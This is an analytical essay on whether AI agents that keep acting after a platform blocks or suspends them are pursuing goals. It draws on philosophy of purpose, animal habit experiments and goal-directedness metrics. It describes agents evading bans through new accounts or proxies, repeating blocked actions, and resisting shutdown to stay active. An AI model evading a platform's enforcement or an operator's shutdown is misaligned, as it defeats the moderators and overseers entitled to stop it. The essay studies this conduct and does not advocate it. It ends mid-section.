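# Persistence after enforcement as a signal of goal-directedness in AI agents

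## What can an AI agent do after its account is blocked?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. Agents now hold accounts on public websites, and the people who run those sites sometimes block them. In September 2026, an agent tried to join Toot Wales, a server on the social network Mastodon, and was suspended. According to jaz (2026), who helps run the server, the agent appealed, arguing that it had done nothing the server's policy prohibits, and also emailed the help line.

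A moderator who receives such an appeal has to decide how to handle it. Researchers have another reason to examine it, because an agent that continues after a refusal appears to be pursuing a goal. That appearance may be misleading, since much of what an agent does after a block depends on its design and instructions, and an outside observer sees little of either.

### What an agent consists of

A language model produces only text, but tools turn some of that text into action. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policing what agents may do, divides tools into functions that gather information, such as reading an email, and functions that change something outside the model, such as making a bank transfer. A control program gives the model its task and a record of the tool calls so far and their results. The model then produces the next tool call or ends the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent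 Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same loop as repeated planning, acting and observing the outcome, and does not count a system without it as an AI agent. If the agent's account is blocked, the block appears in this record as a tool result, much as a mistyped address or a crashed server would. Because the outcome of each step feeds into the next, the agent can try a second approach when the first fails.

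The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the memory, the schedule and often automatic retries. (Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" only for the add-ons and call the part that runs the loop the harness, but the two look the same to someone watching a blocked account.) The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, instructs it and can switch it off. Operators can also intervene partway through, which is easy to miss from outside. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist kept posting on Wikipedia despite a text string that had silenced it days before. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, there is evidence that its operator had changed the code in between.

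Words like "appeals" and "complains" need some care when applied to a machine. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that people would associate its output with planning if a human had produced it, not that the agent has human-like understanding or intent. Similarly, "pursuing a goal" can describe a pattern in behaviour without settling what, if anything, lies behind it.

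### What it takes to carry on

An agent can respond to a block only if information about the block reaches the model. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators must give a clear and specific reason for a block, and they should leave a message on the account's discussion page, called a talk page. This helps only if the agent reads that page. An agent whose tools can only submit edits may get back an error with no explanation, and if it then resubmits the edit, it is reacting to the error rather than to the block. *Persistence after enforcement* is therefore defined narrowly as any further action toward the blocked end after the agent has been told of the block.

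The agent also needs memory. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out that a model keeps nothing between calls except what the surrounding software, called the scaffold, puts back into its prompt. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes the usual arrangement for coding agents. The scaffold loads certain rule files in full before the loop starts. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that subfolder, and ordinary files reach the model only if the agent reads them. Other systems search a store of past notes and load those that resemble the current task.

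Suppose an agent with the standing task of improving articles on forecasting finds a block notice on Monday and records it in an ordinary file. On Tuesday, a new session starts with the same task, and the agent tries to edit again because nothing in the session leads it to open that file. Moderators see an agent ignoring a block, but the model running on Tuesday did not have the notice in its context. If the agent had put the note in a rule file, every later session would have begun with it. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post about its own block, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) similarly observes that block appeals presuppose someone "who persists across sessions".

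After a block, an agent can act again only if something starts it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an execution model in which an agent waits for an event. When one arrives, the software combines the agent's identity, relevant memories, tools and session context into a prompt, then runs the agent in a loop until it meets a stopping condition or reaches a maximum number of steps. The agent then waits for the next event. A week of silence after a block may therefore mean only that no event arrived, and a sudden return may mean that a timer went off or that somebody asked the agent a question.

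Last, the agent needs the means to act. It can write to a help line if it has a mailbox, but not if it has only an editing tool. To come back under another name, it needs a second set of login details or the ability to register an account, and sometimes a new network address. Wikipedia's administrators can extend a block to the address the account last used and any further address from which it tries to edit.

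An agent that stops after its account is blocked may have had no goal to pursue, but it may also have had no other way to continue, or no record of its earlier activity. Stopping is therefore evidence about the agent's goals only when the observer knows that it could have continued.

### Blocks, bans, suspensions and rejections

*Enforcement action* here means any block, ban, suspension, rejection or order to stop that comes from someone entitled to impose it. Platforms use these words differently, and the differences determine what the agent can still do.

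A block on Wikipedia is a technical measure that prevents an account or network address from editing, though a user under a sitewide block can usually still edit their own talk page. A ban, under Wikipedia's banning policy, is a formal prohibition that may cover the whole site or only one page, one topic or contact with one other editor. A ban alone does not stop anyone from editing, although administrators often add a block to enforce it. An agent under a topic ban could therefore keep making the forbidden edits, and they would appear on the page until somebody noticed.

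Blocks work differently on other sites. According to the help page *What happens when an account is blocked?*, a block on Scratch, a programming site popular with children, shuts the owner out of the account altogether. An owner who logs in sees a page with the reason and, in some cases, a form for requesting an unblock. Social networks tend to use the term "suspension", which can be temporary or permanent. A rejection applies only to one piece of work, such as an article draft or a proposed change to a program. It leaves the account intact, so the author can usually submit something else the same day.

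Wikipedia's blocks are meant to prevent damage, and its blocking policy expressly rules out using them as punishment. A blocked agent's request to be unblocked therefore depends on whether the trouble is likely to recur. A user who agrees to stop and seems to have learned from the matter may get the account back early. Administrators may block an unapproved bot without warning, usually with no set end date. Wikipedia does permit bots whose owners disclose them and whose use the community's editors have approved, as Greig noted in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

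### Appeal and evasion

An appeal is a request, made through a channel the platform provides, to review or lift an enforcement action. Wikipedia has several such channels. A banned editor who can still edit their talk page may post an appeal there and ask someone to copy it to the right noticeboard. An editor without talk page access can use an online ticket system. If there are serious questions about how the community reached its decision, an editor can email the Arbitration Committee, a panel that handles the site's hardest disputes. The banning policy warns against overusing the talk page and ticket system, so a legitimate appeal can become a nuisance if the editor keeps repeating it.

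A blocked editor may not open a new account, even just to file the appeal. Wikipedia treats that as a new violation and will usually block the new account too. Evasion can also lengthen the original ban. In the policy's example, someone who tries to evade a ten-month ban in the sixth month may have the ten months restarted, for a total of sixteen months.

*Ban evasion* means returning under another account or identity while a ban is in force. It is easily confused with sockpuppetry, but *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) distinguishes the two by timing. A ban evader opens each new account after the last one was shut, while a sockpuppeteer runs several at once, often to make one opinion look like many. This matters for persistence because only an account opened after a block could be a reaction to it. Wikipedia's policy calls both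 practices "sockpuppetry", so a Wikipedia user with a record of it may not have evaded a ban.

The same Wikipedia policy applies sanctions to people rather than accounts, and it expects a bot's account to be clearly linked to its owner's. On a natural reading, the person sanctioned when an AI agent is blocked is its operator. If that operator started a second agent, on a different model and with no memory of the first, Wikipedia could treat the second agent's edits as evasion even though it had continued nothing from the first. The rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent persisted, though it makes good sense for keeping order on a website.

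### Five responses

Most of what a blocked agent might do falls into five categories. The table lists Wikipedia's rules, which are unusually explicit.

| Response | Example | Do the rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The account makes no further edits | Yes |
| Ask or appeal through the offered channel | The agent posts an unblock request on its talk page | Yes, within reason |
| Repeat the same action | The agent submits the same edit again | No; a block stops the edit, and under a ban it is a violation |
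| Take the matter to another venue | The agent complains on a blog or another site | Mostly outside Wikipedia's reach, but threats meant to coerce editors are grounds for a block |
| Return by another identity or route | The agent registers a new account, edits while logged out or gets someone else to post for it | No, with narrow exceptions |

An agent can give more than one of these responses; the Mastodon agent both appealed and wrote to the help line. Under the exceptions in the bottom row, a user whose only offence was an unsuitable username may open a new account under a better name, and an editor may post material at a blocked user's direction if the editor can show that the changes are productive and has independent reasons for making them. Complaints elsewhere are the hardest to classify, because a blog post about a block would count as persistence only if it were an attempt to reverse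 the block, and it may have no bearing on the blocked goal.

A blocked agent can pursue the same goal by permitted or forbidden means. Suppose its task is to get a certain article onto Wikipedia. It could do this through a successful appeal, a second account, or a willing stranger. The rules rightly treat these responses very differently, but whether a response breaks the rules is a separate question from whether it is goal-directed. An agent that files careful appeals for months might be pursuing its goal more steadily than one that registers a second account and then moves on to something else.

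"Pursuing" needs a definition that does not depend on impressions. A simple first definition of *goal-directedness* is the degree to which behaviour is explained by an outcome it tends to bring about, so that the behaviour changes when the route to that outcome changes or the outcome loses its value. For example, someone whose train to a meeting is cancelled takes the bus, but stays at home if the meeting is called off. A program that requests the same web page every ten minutes keeps requesting it even after the page has moved or nobody wants it any longer. Repeating an action like this, regardless of why the last attempt failed, is a *retry loop*. Switching to a different means after the first has closed is a *route change*.

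A block closes one route to an outcome but usually doesn't change the outcome's value, so moderators' routine blocks resemble half of a test for goal-directedness. It is unclear which of the five responses, if any, is evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal, because some have other possible explanations. A retry setting in the scaffold could cause a repeated edit. The block notice itself could prompt an appeal. Scratch shows some users the appeal form together with the reason for the block, and a model that follows whatever text it is given might fill in the form. Opening a new account looks most like determination, but an operator could have registered the account by hand and given the agent the password.

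## Why would carrying on after a block point to a goal?

Opening a second account looks like determination because people also find another route when one closes. Psychologists were using this as a test of purpose in the nineteenth century. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) used it to separate the movements that psychology should study from those that belong to physics. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing stands between them, but if somebody builds a wall there, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they reach the magnet depends on chance, but "with the lover it is the end which is fixed".

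James's second example, unlike his first, shows that pursuing a goal can require first moving away from it. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving a short way back down to the rim would free them. A frog in the same place explores until it finds the rim and escapes, even though it has to swim away from the air to do so. An appeal is also an indirect step. Writing to a moderator adds nothing to an encyclopedia article, and it helps only because the moderator may then lift the block.

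For William James, pursuing future ends and choosing means to them was the mark of a mind. He contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet when a wall separates them. On a website, an agent that resubmits an identical edit after a block behaves like the filings, while one that reads the block notice and asks for a review behaves more like Romeo.

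James reported an experiment that clarifies the argument but also raises a problem for it. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a machine could not do this, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. A machine would only wave the stump, which some frogs did. In an AI agent, waving the stump corresponds to retrying the blocked action, and using the left foot corresponds to trying another route. But the frog has no head, so either its spinal cord has purposes or switching means after a failure doesn't require a mind. James did not say whether Pflüger and Lewes had reasoned correctly.

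The frog might have a second reflex that takes over when the stinging continues. Programmers often write fallbacks like this, such as having an agent try the email tool if the editing tool returns an error. An agent with that rule would change route once after a block, then get stuck at the first obstacle the programmer had not foreseen. One route change is therefore modest evidence of a goal, while several different ones in response to obstacles nobody planned for are much better evidence.

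### Purpose in rats and torpedoes

James still described an idea of the end as helping to produce the action, but Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who worked with rats in mazes, wanted a criterion that an experimenter could apply by watching. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he called behaviour purposive when it is teachable with respect to some end, meaning that the animal tries various things when it fails and comes to favour those that reach the end more efficiently. This adds learning to James's test. An agent that addresses the reason for its first appeal's rejection in a second appeal meets Tolman's standard better than one that sends the same text twice.

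Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow extended the idea to machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They thought that only some machines have a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo has one because signals from the target steer it. The gap between where the torpedo is and where it should be controls what it does next, and the correction reduces the gap. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock, by contrast, runs in an orderly way but towards no particular final state, and a gun can serve the shooter's purpose without having one of its own.

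Rosenblueth and colleagues applied the same analysis to machines and animals, although the two differ greatly inside. Observers can therefore apply it to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent has experiences. The analysis also allows for purposeful behaviour without correction. A snake probably strikes too fast to adjust to a frog's position midway, but even if it misses, it was still striking at the frog.

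### Persistence and plasticity

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel turned these ideas into a two-part definition, which Tugby (2024) sets out in *Teleology*. A system is *plastic* if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if it adjusts along the way, taking another path when something blocks the first. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates both with a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat is plastic because it gets to the food from any entrance, and persistent because it finds another way when someone blocks a passage.

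Nagel's "persistence" is narrower than both the everyday word and *persistence after enforcement*. An agent that submits the same edit forty times after a block shows persistence after enforcement but doesn't meet Nagel's criterion, which requires something much closer to a route change.

Nagel also gave a more formal version. Take a system S with parts A, B and C, and a goal state G. Suppose a change in A, which Nagel called a primary variation, would take S out of G if B and C stayed as they were. S is directed towards G if B and C then change in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat switches on the heating. For a blocked agent, G might be that a certain article appears on the site. The loss of editing rights is the primary variation, and a request to another editor could compensate for it. The definition doesn't specify the mechanism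 that compensates. A system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of changes.

Software can be goal-directed even though it follows a program, but following a program isn't enough. As Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which a program controls but which lacks persistence. A thermostat meets the definition, although its behaviour is entirely mechanical.

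Nagel's approach has more trouble with failure, because an agent whose appeals all fail never reaches G. Tugby considers such cases the most serious problem for the approach. Kodaj's wording helps because it defines a goal through a *disposition* to reach G that is both plastic and persistent. An agent can have this disposition without ever getting its article published, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The evidence for a goal is then how the agent adjusts, much more than how often it succeeds.

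*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a related definition in terms of physical systems. An optimizing system moves from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It repeatedly adjusts a guess *x* by a small step in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. Most systems don't recover like this. If someone moves one ball on a busy billiard table, all the balls may come to rest in different places.

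Flint's definition applies to a whole system without identifying which part does the optimizing. This matters for blocked agents because the system that returns after a block may be the model, the scaffold and the operator together. If the operator registers a new account by hand, the combined system has recovered from a disturbance, although the model contributed nothing. Flint also counts a tree as an optimizing system, because it can grow a new trunk after being cut down at the base, but not as a goal-directed agent.

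### The ball in the bowl

The standard counterexample to all these definitions is a ball in a bowl. It returns to the bottom from any side, however often someone pushes it, and it rolls around small bumps on the way. It seems to be both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and points out that such systems are everywhere. If an agent's return after a block is like a ball's return after a push, it is very weak evidence that the agent has a goal.

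One reply accepts that the ball is goal-directed, but only very weakly. Tugby considers this a reasonable option, and Flint adopts it. Flint imagines adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone puts up a barrier, the ball on its own stays behind it, but the robot lifts the ball over. The two systems differ in the range of obstacles they can overcome.

Kodaj goes further and denies that the ball is persistent at all. If someone fits barriers inside the bowl so that it resembles a maze, the ball gets stuck, while a rat would find its way through. This seems broadly right, although a ball does get past a pebble when the slope carries it round. The ball cannot go uphill for a while to come down later, except when momentum happens to take it over a ridge. James's bubbles failed in the same way. A useful question is therefore whether a blocked agent takes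 steps that help it reach its end only by making later steps possible.

Nagel tried to exclude the ball in the bowl by looking inside the system. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the steam entering an engine. Without a connection between the governor and the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so it takes a particular construction to link them. With the ball, the laws of motion fix both the displacement and the force that restores it. Bedau answers with odd pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, which adds a second independent variable. Another has a steel bob above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Nagel later required the system's own structure to bring about the balance, but the bowl is also structure, since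 the ball no longer returns if the bowl is shattered.

Bedau concludes that complexity is the wrong thing to look for and that goal-directed behaviour has to be good for something. A marble in a bowl would qualify as part of a goal-directed system if it served as an animal's organ of balance. Kodaj objects to this sort of condition with the example of a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden for no reason. The man clearly has a goal, but reaching it is neither good nor bad. Bedau's condition would also be of little use to a moderator. A spam agent that returns after a block might benefit its operator or nobody, and knowing which would not help to predict what the agent does at the next obstacle. The most useful reply for making that prediction is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, even if this means conceding a tiny amount of it to a ball.

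### Telling goals from habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. The two look the same as long as the food keeps coming. Psychologists tell them apart using *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the outcome worthless to the animal and see whether the behaviour stops.

The method became standard after experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a later version, in which rats learned to press two levers, each for its own reward. The researchers then satiated the rats on one reward to make it less appealing. For the first five minutes of the test, both levers were present but neither delivered a reward. The rats pressed significantly less on the lever whose reward had lost its appeal (p < 0.001).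 Drug treatment made no detectable difference. Since neither lever was giving rewards, the rats must have been combining what they knew about each lever with what its reward was now worth to them.

*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* expresses the result of such a test as an index:

(V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of presses for the reward that kept its value, and D is the number for the devalued one. A rat that presses 60 times for the first and 20 for the second scores 0.5, which suggests a goal, while a rat that presses 40 times for each scores 0, which suggests a habit.

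Withholding the rewards during the test is essential, as *Stimulus control of habits* illustrates. The researchers gave some rats an aversion to sucrose pellets by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. These rats pressed the levers as much as the others while the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less once the pellets came back. If the researchers had run only the second test, they might have mistaken a habit for goal-directed behavior, because a rat that gets something unpleasant after each press can learn to stop without ever having had a goal.

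Long practice can make an action persist even after its reward loses value. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, devaluing the reward after extended training did not reduce lever pressing in an unrewarded test. Habits and goals can also guide behavior at the same time. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing for a devalued reward but visited the food tray less often. A blocked agent could show a similar mixture if its scaffold resubmits an edit on a timer while its model writes appeals only as long as the article is still wanted.

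Three other methods from the animal laboratory change something else. In *contingency degradation*, the reward keeps its value, but the action no longer makes it more likely. The relevant quantity is

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

The experimenter reduces ΔP to zero by delivering food as often when the rat does nothing as when it presses. A rat that presses to get food should then slow down, while one that presses out of habit can continue for some time. The situation would be similar on a site where every block expires after a day regardless of what the user does. Appealing would not make the agent more likely to return, though it might let the agent return sooner.

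*Extinction* means that the reward stops altogether, and an animal's resistance to extinction is how long it continues anyway. Of all these measures, this one most resembles what a moderator sees when an agent keeps trying long after its attempts have stopped working. But it is a poor sign of a goal. Animals rewarded only occasionally during training usually persist longer than animals rewarded every time, because they are used to runs of failures. A model whose training included many tool calls that failed before one succeeded might retry for a similar reason.

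In a *progressive-ratio schedule*, the number of presses required for each reward keeps rising. The first pellet may take one press, the next two and a later one fifty, until the animal gives up. The point at which it stops shows how much work it will do for the reward, but does not by itself show whether it is acting from a goal or a habit. It is also unclear what effort would mean for software. An agent does not tire after a hundred attempts as a rat does, although the operator's budget or a step limit may end the run.

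Repetition alone may just be habit. Stronger evidence of a goal is that the agent tries other routes to an outcome and stops when that outcome loses its value. Suppose an agent has the task of getting an article onto Wikipedia. After a block it requests a review, and when that fails it asks on its talk page whether another editor would look at the draft. Then someone else publishes a good article on the subject. If the agent stops, it was probably pursuing the article. If it keeps appealing, it may be acting from habit, or the observer may have guessed the wrong goal and the agent may be trying to recover the account.

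The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this second possibility as a general difficulty. A rat always touches its food before eating it, so any behaviour that leads to eating also leads to touching, and either could be the goal. Kodaj replies that when two outcomes are distinct, an experimenter can arrange for one to occur without the other. In the agent's case, the experimenter could publish the article while leaving the account blocked, or restore the account after the article has become pointless.

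### Why stopping is weak evidence

An agent that stops after a block may still have a goal. Kodaj argues that if the rat stops at obstacles it could overcome, it is probably not hungry. That inference is reasonable for a rat in a maze, which has no rules to respect and usually gains nothing by waiting. It is much less reasonable for an agent with an account on a website, because the agent may stop to respect the site's rules or because it gains something by waiting. This is true even if the observer knows that the agent had the memory and the tools to continue.

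An agent that stops after a block may still have a strong goal. It may rank its task below an instruction to obey moderators, just as someone who badly wants to see a sold-out play doesn't normally break into the theatre. Or it may see no chance of success, in which case another attempt would only use up its budget.

An agent can also pursue a goal by waiting. Kodaj mentions a ruler who is determined to conquer Prussia but holds back because a delay could make the victory more decisive. On Wikipedia, a block may end early if the trouble seems unlikely to recur, so a blocked agent's best way back could be to stay quiet for a month. During that month, at least, it would look exactly like an agent that had lost interest.

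An agent may even stop because it is trying to get the goal right. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system sure of its goal has no reason to revise its understanding when a person intervenes. If the system is unsure, it has much less reason to resist, because the intervention may mean that it was wrong about what people wanted. By this argument, a block can be useful information for an agent that is trying to help Wikipedia's readers.

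A route change after a block can be much stronger evidence for a goal than stopping is against one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all blocked agents are pursuing a goal. Of every 100 agents with a goal, 70 stop for reasons like those above and 30 find another route. Of every 100 without one, 98 stop and 2 change route because of a fallback rule or an operator's help. An observer who sees a route change can then be about 94% confident that the agent has a goal (30 cases out of 32). An observer who sees an agent stop should lower the estimate only from 50% to about 42% (70 out of 168). The 94% figure depends heavily on how rarely fallback rules and operators cause route changes. If they caused 20 per 100 instead of 2, confidence would be only 60%.

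### Three kinds of goal

Even good evidence that an agent has a goal does not settle what kind of goal it is. The simplest kind is a *task goal*, which comes from the agent's instructions, such as getting an article published or a change to a program accepted. Like a torpedo's target, it is set from outside but still guides what the agent does. A *standing goal* is one the agent brings to many different tasks, for example because training left it with a tendency to defend its own work. The third kind is *staying active*, which means continuing to run and keeping the access it needs to act.

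Flint's idea of *retargetability* helps separate task goals from standing goals. A system is retargetable if a very small change can make it pursue a different target equally well. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it move a vase to a different spot, but no comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different place. If an operator changes one sentence of the instructions and the agent drops the blocked article for something else, it had a task goal. If it returns to the old dispute while working on an unrelated task, a standing goal becomes more plausible, unless its memory files contained an instruction to go back.

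A goal of staying active sounds the most alarming, and people can easily read it into an agent's protest against a block. Chin stresses that this goal need not involve any wish to live. An agent cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so almost any task gives it some reason to keep running. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, using the example of a chess program that cannot win if someone turns it off mid-game. Nick Bostrom later developed the argument under the name *instrumental convergence*.

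An agent blocked from one website can still run and use its other tools, so opening a second account is more naturally a means to complete its task than an attempt at survival. Resisting the operator's order to shut down would be more relevant evidence of a survival goal, but that too could serve an unfinished task. If the agent valued staying active only as a means, it should stop resisting once the operator accepts the work or cancels it. An agent that still resisted after that would be treating its own continued operation as an end.

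## How is goal-directedness measured, and where does persistence enter?

To measure goal-directedness, an observer has to compare what an agent does with what it would do if it were pursuing a given goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general formula called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). An agent's MEG score is how much better an observer predicts its behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

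### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Suppose an administrator has blocked an agent that is trying to get an article onto Wikipedia. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that at each step the agent can only resubmit the edit or appeal, and that only an appeal can succeed.

The observer first chooses a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Here it gives 1 if the article appears and 0 if it doesn't.

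The observer then works out how agents with this goal would behave at every level of competence. A perfect agent would always appeal, but real agents make mistakes. So for each average utility that an agent could attain, the observer uses as a model the policy that attains it but is otherwise as random as possible. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent picks each action in each situation. The randomness avoids assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. If there were two equally promising kinds of appeal, for example, the model policy would split evenly between them. With only two options, the model policies cover every probability of appealing, from 0% to 100%.

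Finally, the observer finds the model policy that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compares it with uniform guessing:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here m is a model policy, d is the action the agent takes, s is the situation it is in and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E averages over how the agent actually behaves.

If the agent appeals 90% of the time, the best model also appeals 90% of the time. On average, this model gives the agent's choices a log-probability of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

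| How often the agent appeals | Score per decision (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

An agent that persists after a block makes more decisions than one that stops, so it gives an observer more evidence for or against goal-directedness. One appeal is weak evidence, since a coin flip would have produced it half the time. If the agent makes ten decisions about whether to appeal and appeals in nine of them, that record is about forty times as probable under the model that gives each appeal a 90% probability as it is under coin-flipping.

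Success is also stronger evidence of goal-directedness when the goal is harder to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal area without stepping off a cliff. When they widened the goal area from one square to four, the goal-directedness score of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well by accident. For an agent blocked on a website, "remain active somehow" is a similarly broad goal. Nearly anything the agent does after the block would serve it, so the goal is easy to read into the agent's behaviour and hard to support with evidence. Getting one particular article published is a narrower goal, so behaviour that serves it is better evidence.

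### How a retry loop can score well

A program that resubmits the same edit forever can get the highest possible score for goal-directedness, though it should get a low one. Suppose the observer chooses a utility function that gives 1 for every resubmission. The program always resubmits, so this goal predicts its behavior perfectly and it scores 0.69, well above the agent that appeals nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough choice of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They recommend scoring agents on outcomes in the world instead, such as whether the article appears.

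That helps less than one might expect, because the formula scores a policy that reliably defeats a goal as high as one that reliably serves it. In the example, resubmitting never gets the article published, so a program that always resubmits does as badly as possible at the goal, but it would again score 0.69. The paper mentions the fix in a footnote, which is to make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The program then scores −0.69.

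Even the corrected score can mislead if the observer sees the agent in only one kind of situation. When a server is overloaded, resubmitting may be the best way to get an edit through, so the program's score of 0.69 would be justified. But the score would not show that the program would also keep resubmitting after a block. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions the observer has sampled, and the paper leaves the problem of separating real goals from ones that merely fit those conditions to future work.

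A high score for recovering an account is also poor evidence that an agent values the account for its own sake. The paper proves that if an agent can affect one outcome only through a second, its score for the second is at least as high as its score for the first. Suppose a blocked agent can influence the article only by getting its account back. Its score for the account must then be at least as high as its score for the article, even if it has no other use for the account.

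A moderator could not compute MEG from a site's logs, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would have achieved. A researcher with a copy of the site could run them.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. This definition deals directly with the overloaded server. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as using two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables record what happens, such as whether the agent submits an edit and whether the article appears. *Mechanism* variables describe the rules that connect these events, such as what the site does with a submitted edit. The researcher changes a mechanism and looks for a change in how the system chooses.

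A block changes a mechanism of this kind, because submitting an edit no longer changes the page. If the agent switches to something else because its edits no longer work, it meets the definition. A retry loop doesn't meet it, because it keeps submitting edits as before. A block is therefore more informative than a long record of ordinary editing, in which a habit and a goal would often produce the same edits.

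A block stops an agent's edits from taking effect, but it usually also shows the agent a notice, which may itself prompt an appeal. An observer who sees an appeal can't tell whether the notice or the loss of editing caused it. To separate the two, researchers would have to test each change alone, for example by showing the notice to an agent whose account can still edit.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method leaves open what counts as a mechanism. A researcher could describe the block as a change in the site's rules, or as one more event the agent observes, like a new message. The two descriptions can represent the same situation, yet the method may find an agent under one and none under the other. They also criticize the method for giving a yes-or-no answer, since goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. In practice, the first problem looks manageable for blocks, because it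 is fairly natural to treat a site's permissions as rules. The second is more serious for an observer who wants to compare agents.

### Correcting for ability

An agent may do badly at a task because it isn't able to do better, which says little about how hard it was trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

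GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should let it reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm, so it scores 2/3. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that height.

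To estimate R_able, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In the Information Gathering task, a model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, typically off by 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors in that test, then simulated a model that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

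The other three tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and only has to state its answer. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes distract it. The Combined task adds the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. To check whether long conversations caused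 the shortfall, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. These models generally did better that way than on the whole task, so conversation length was not the full explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. This order differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. These models are now well behind the best, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

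Correcting for ability would also make it fairer to compare blocked agents with different tools, since each would be scored against what it could have done. But a low score would still be ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given them other aims, such as finishing promptly. An agent that could evade a block but doesn't, perhaps because it gives more weight to the site's rules, would score low on the goal of getting its article published.

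### Rebuilding a fallen tower

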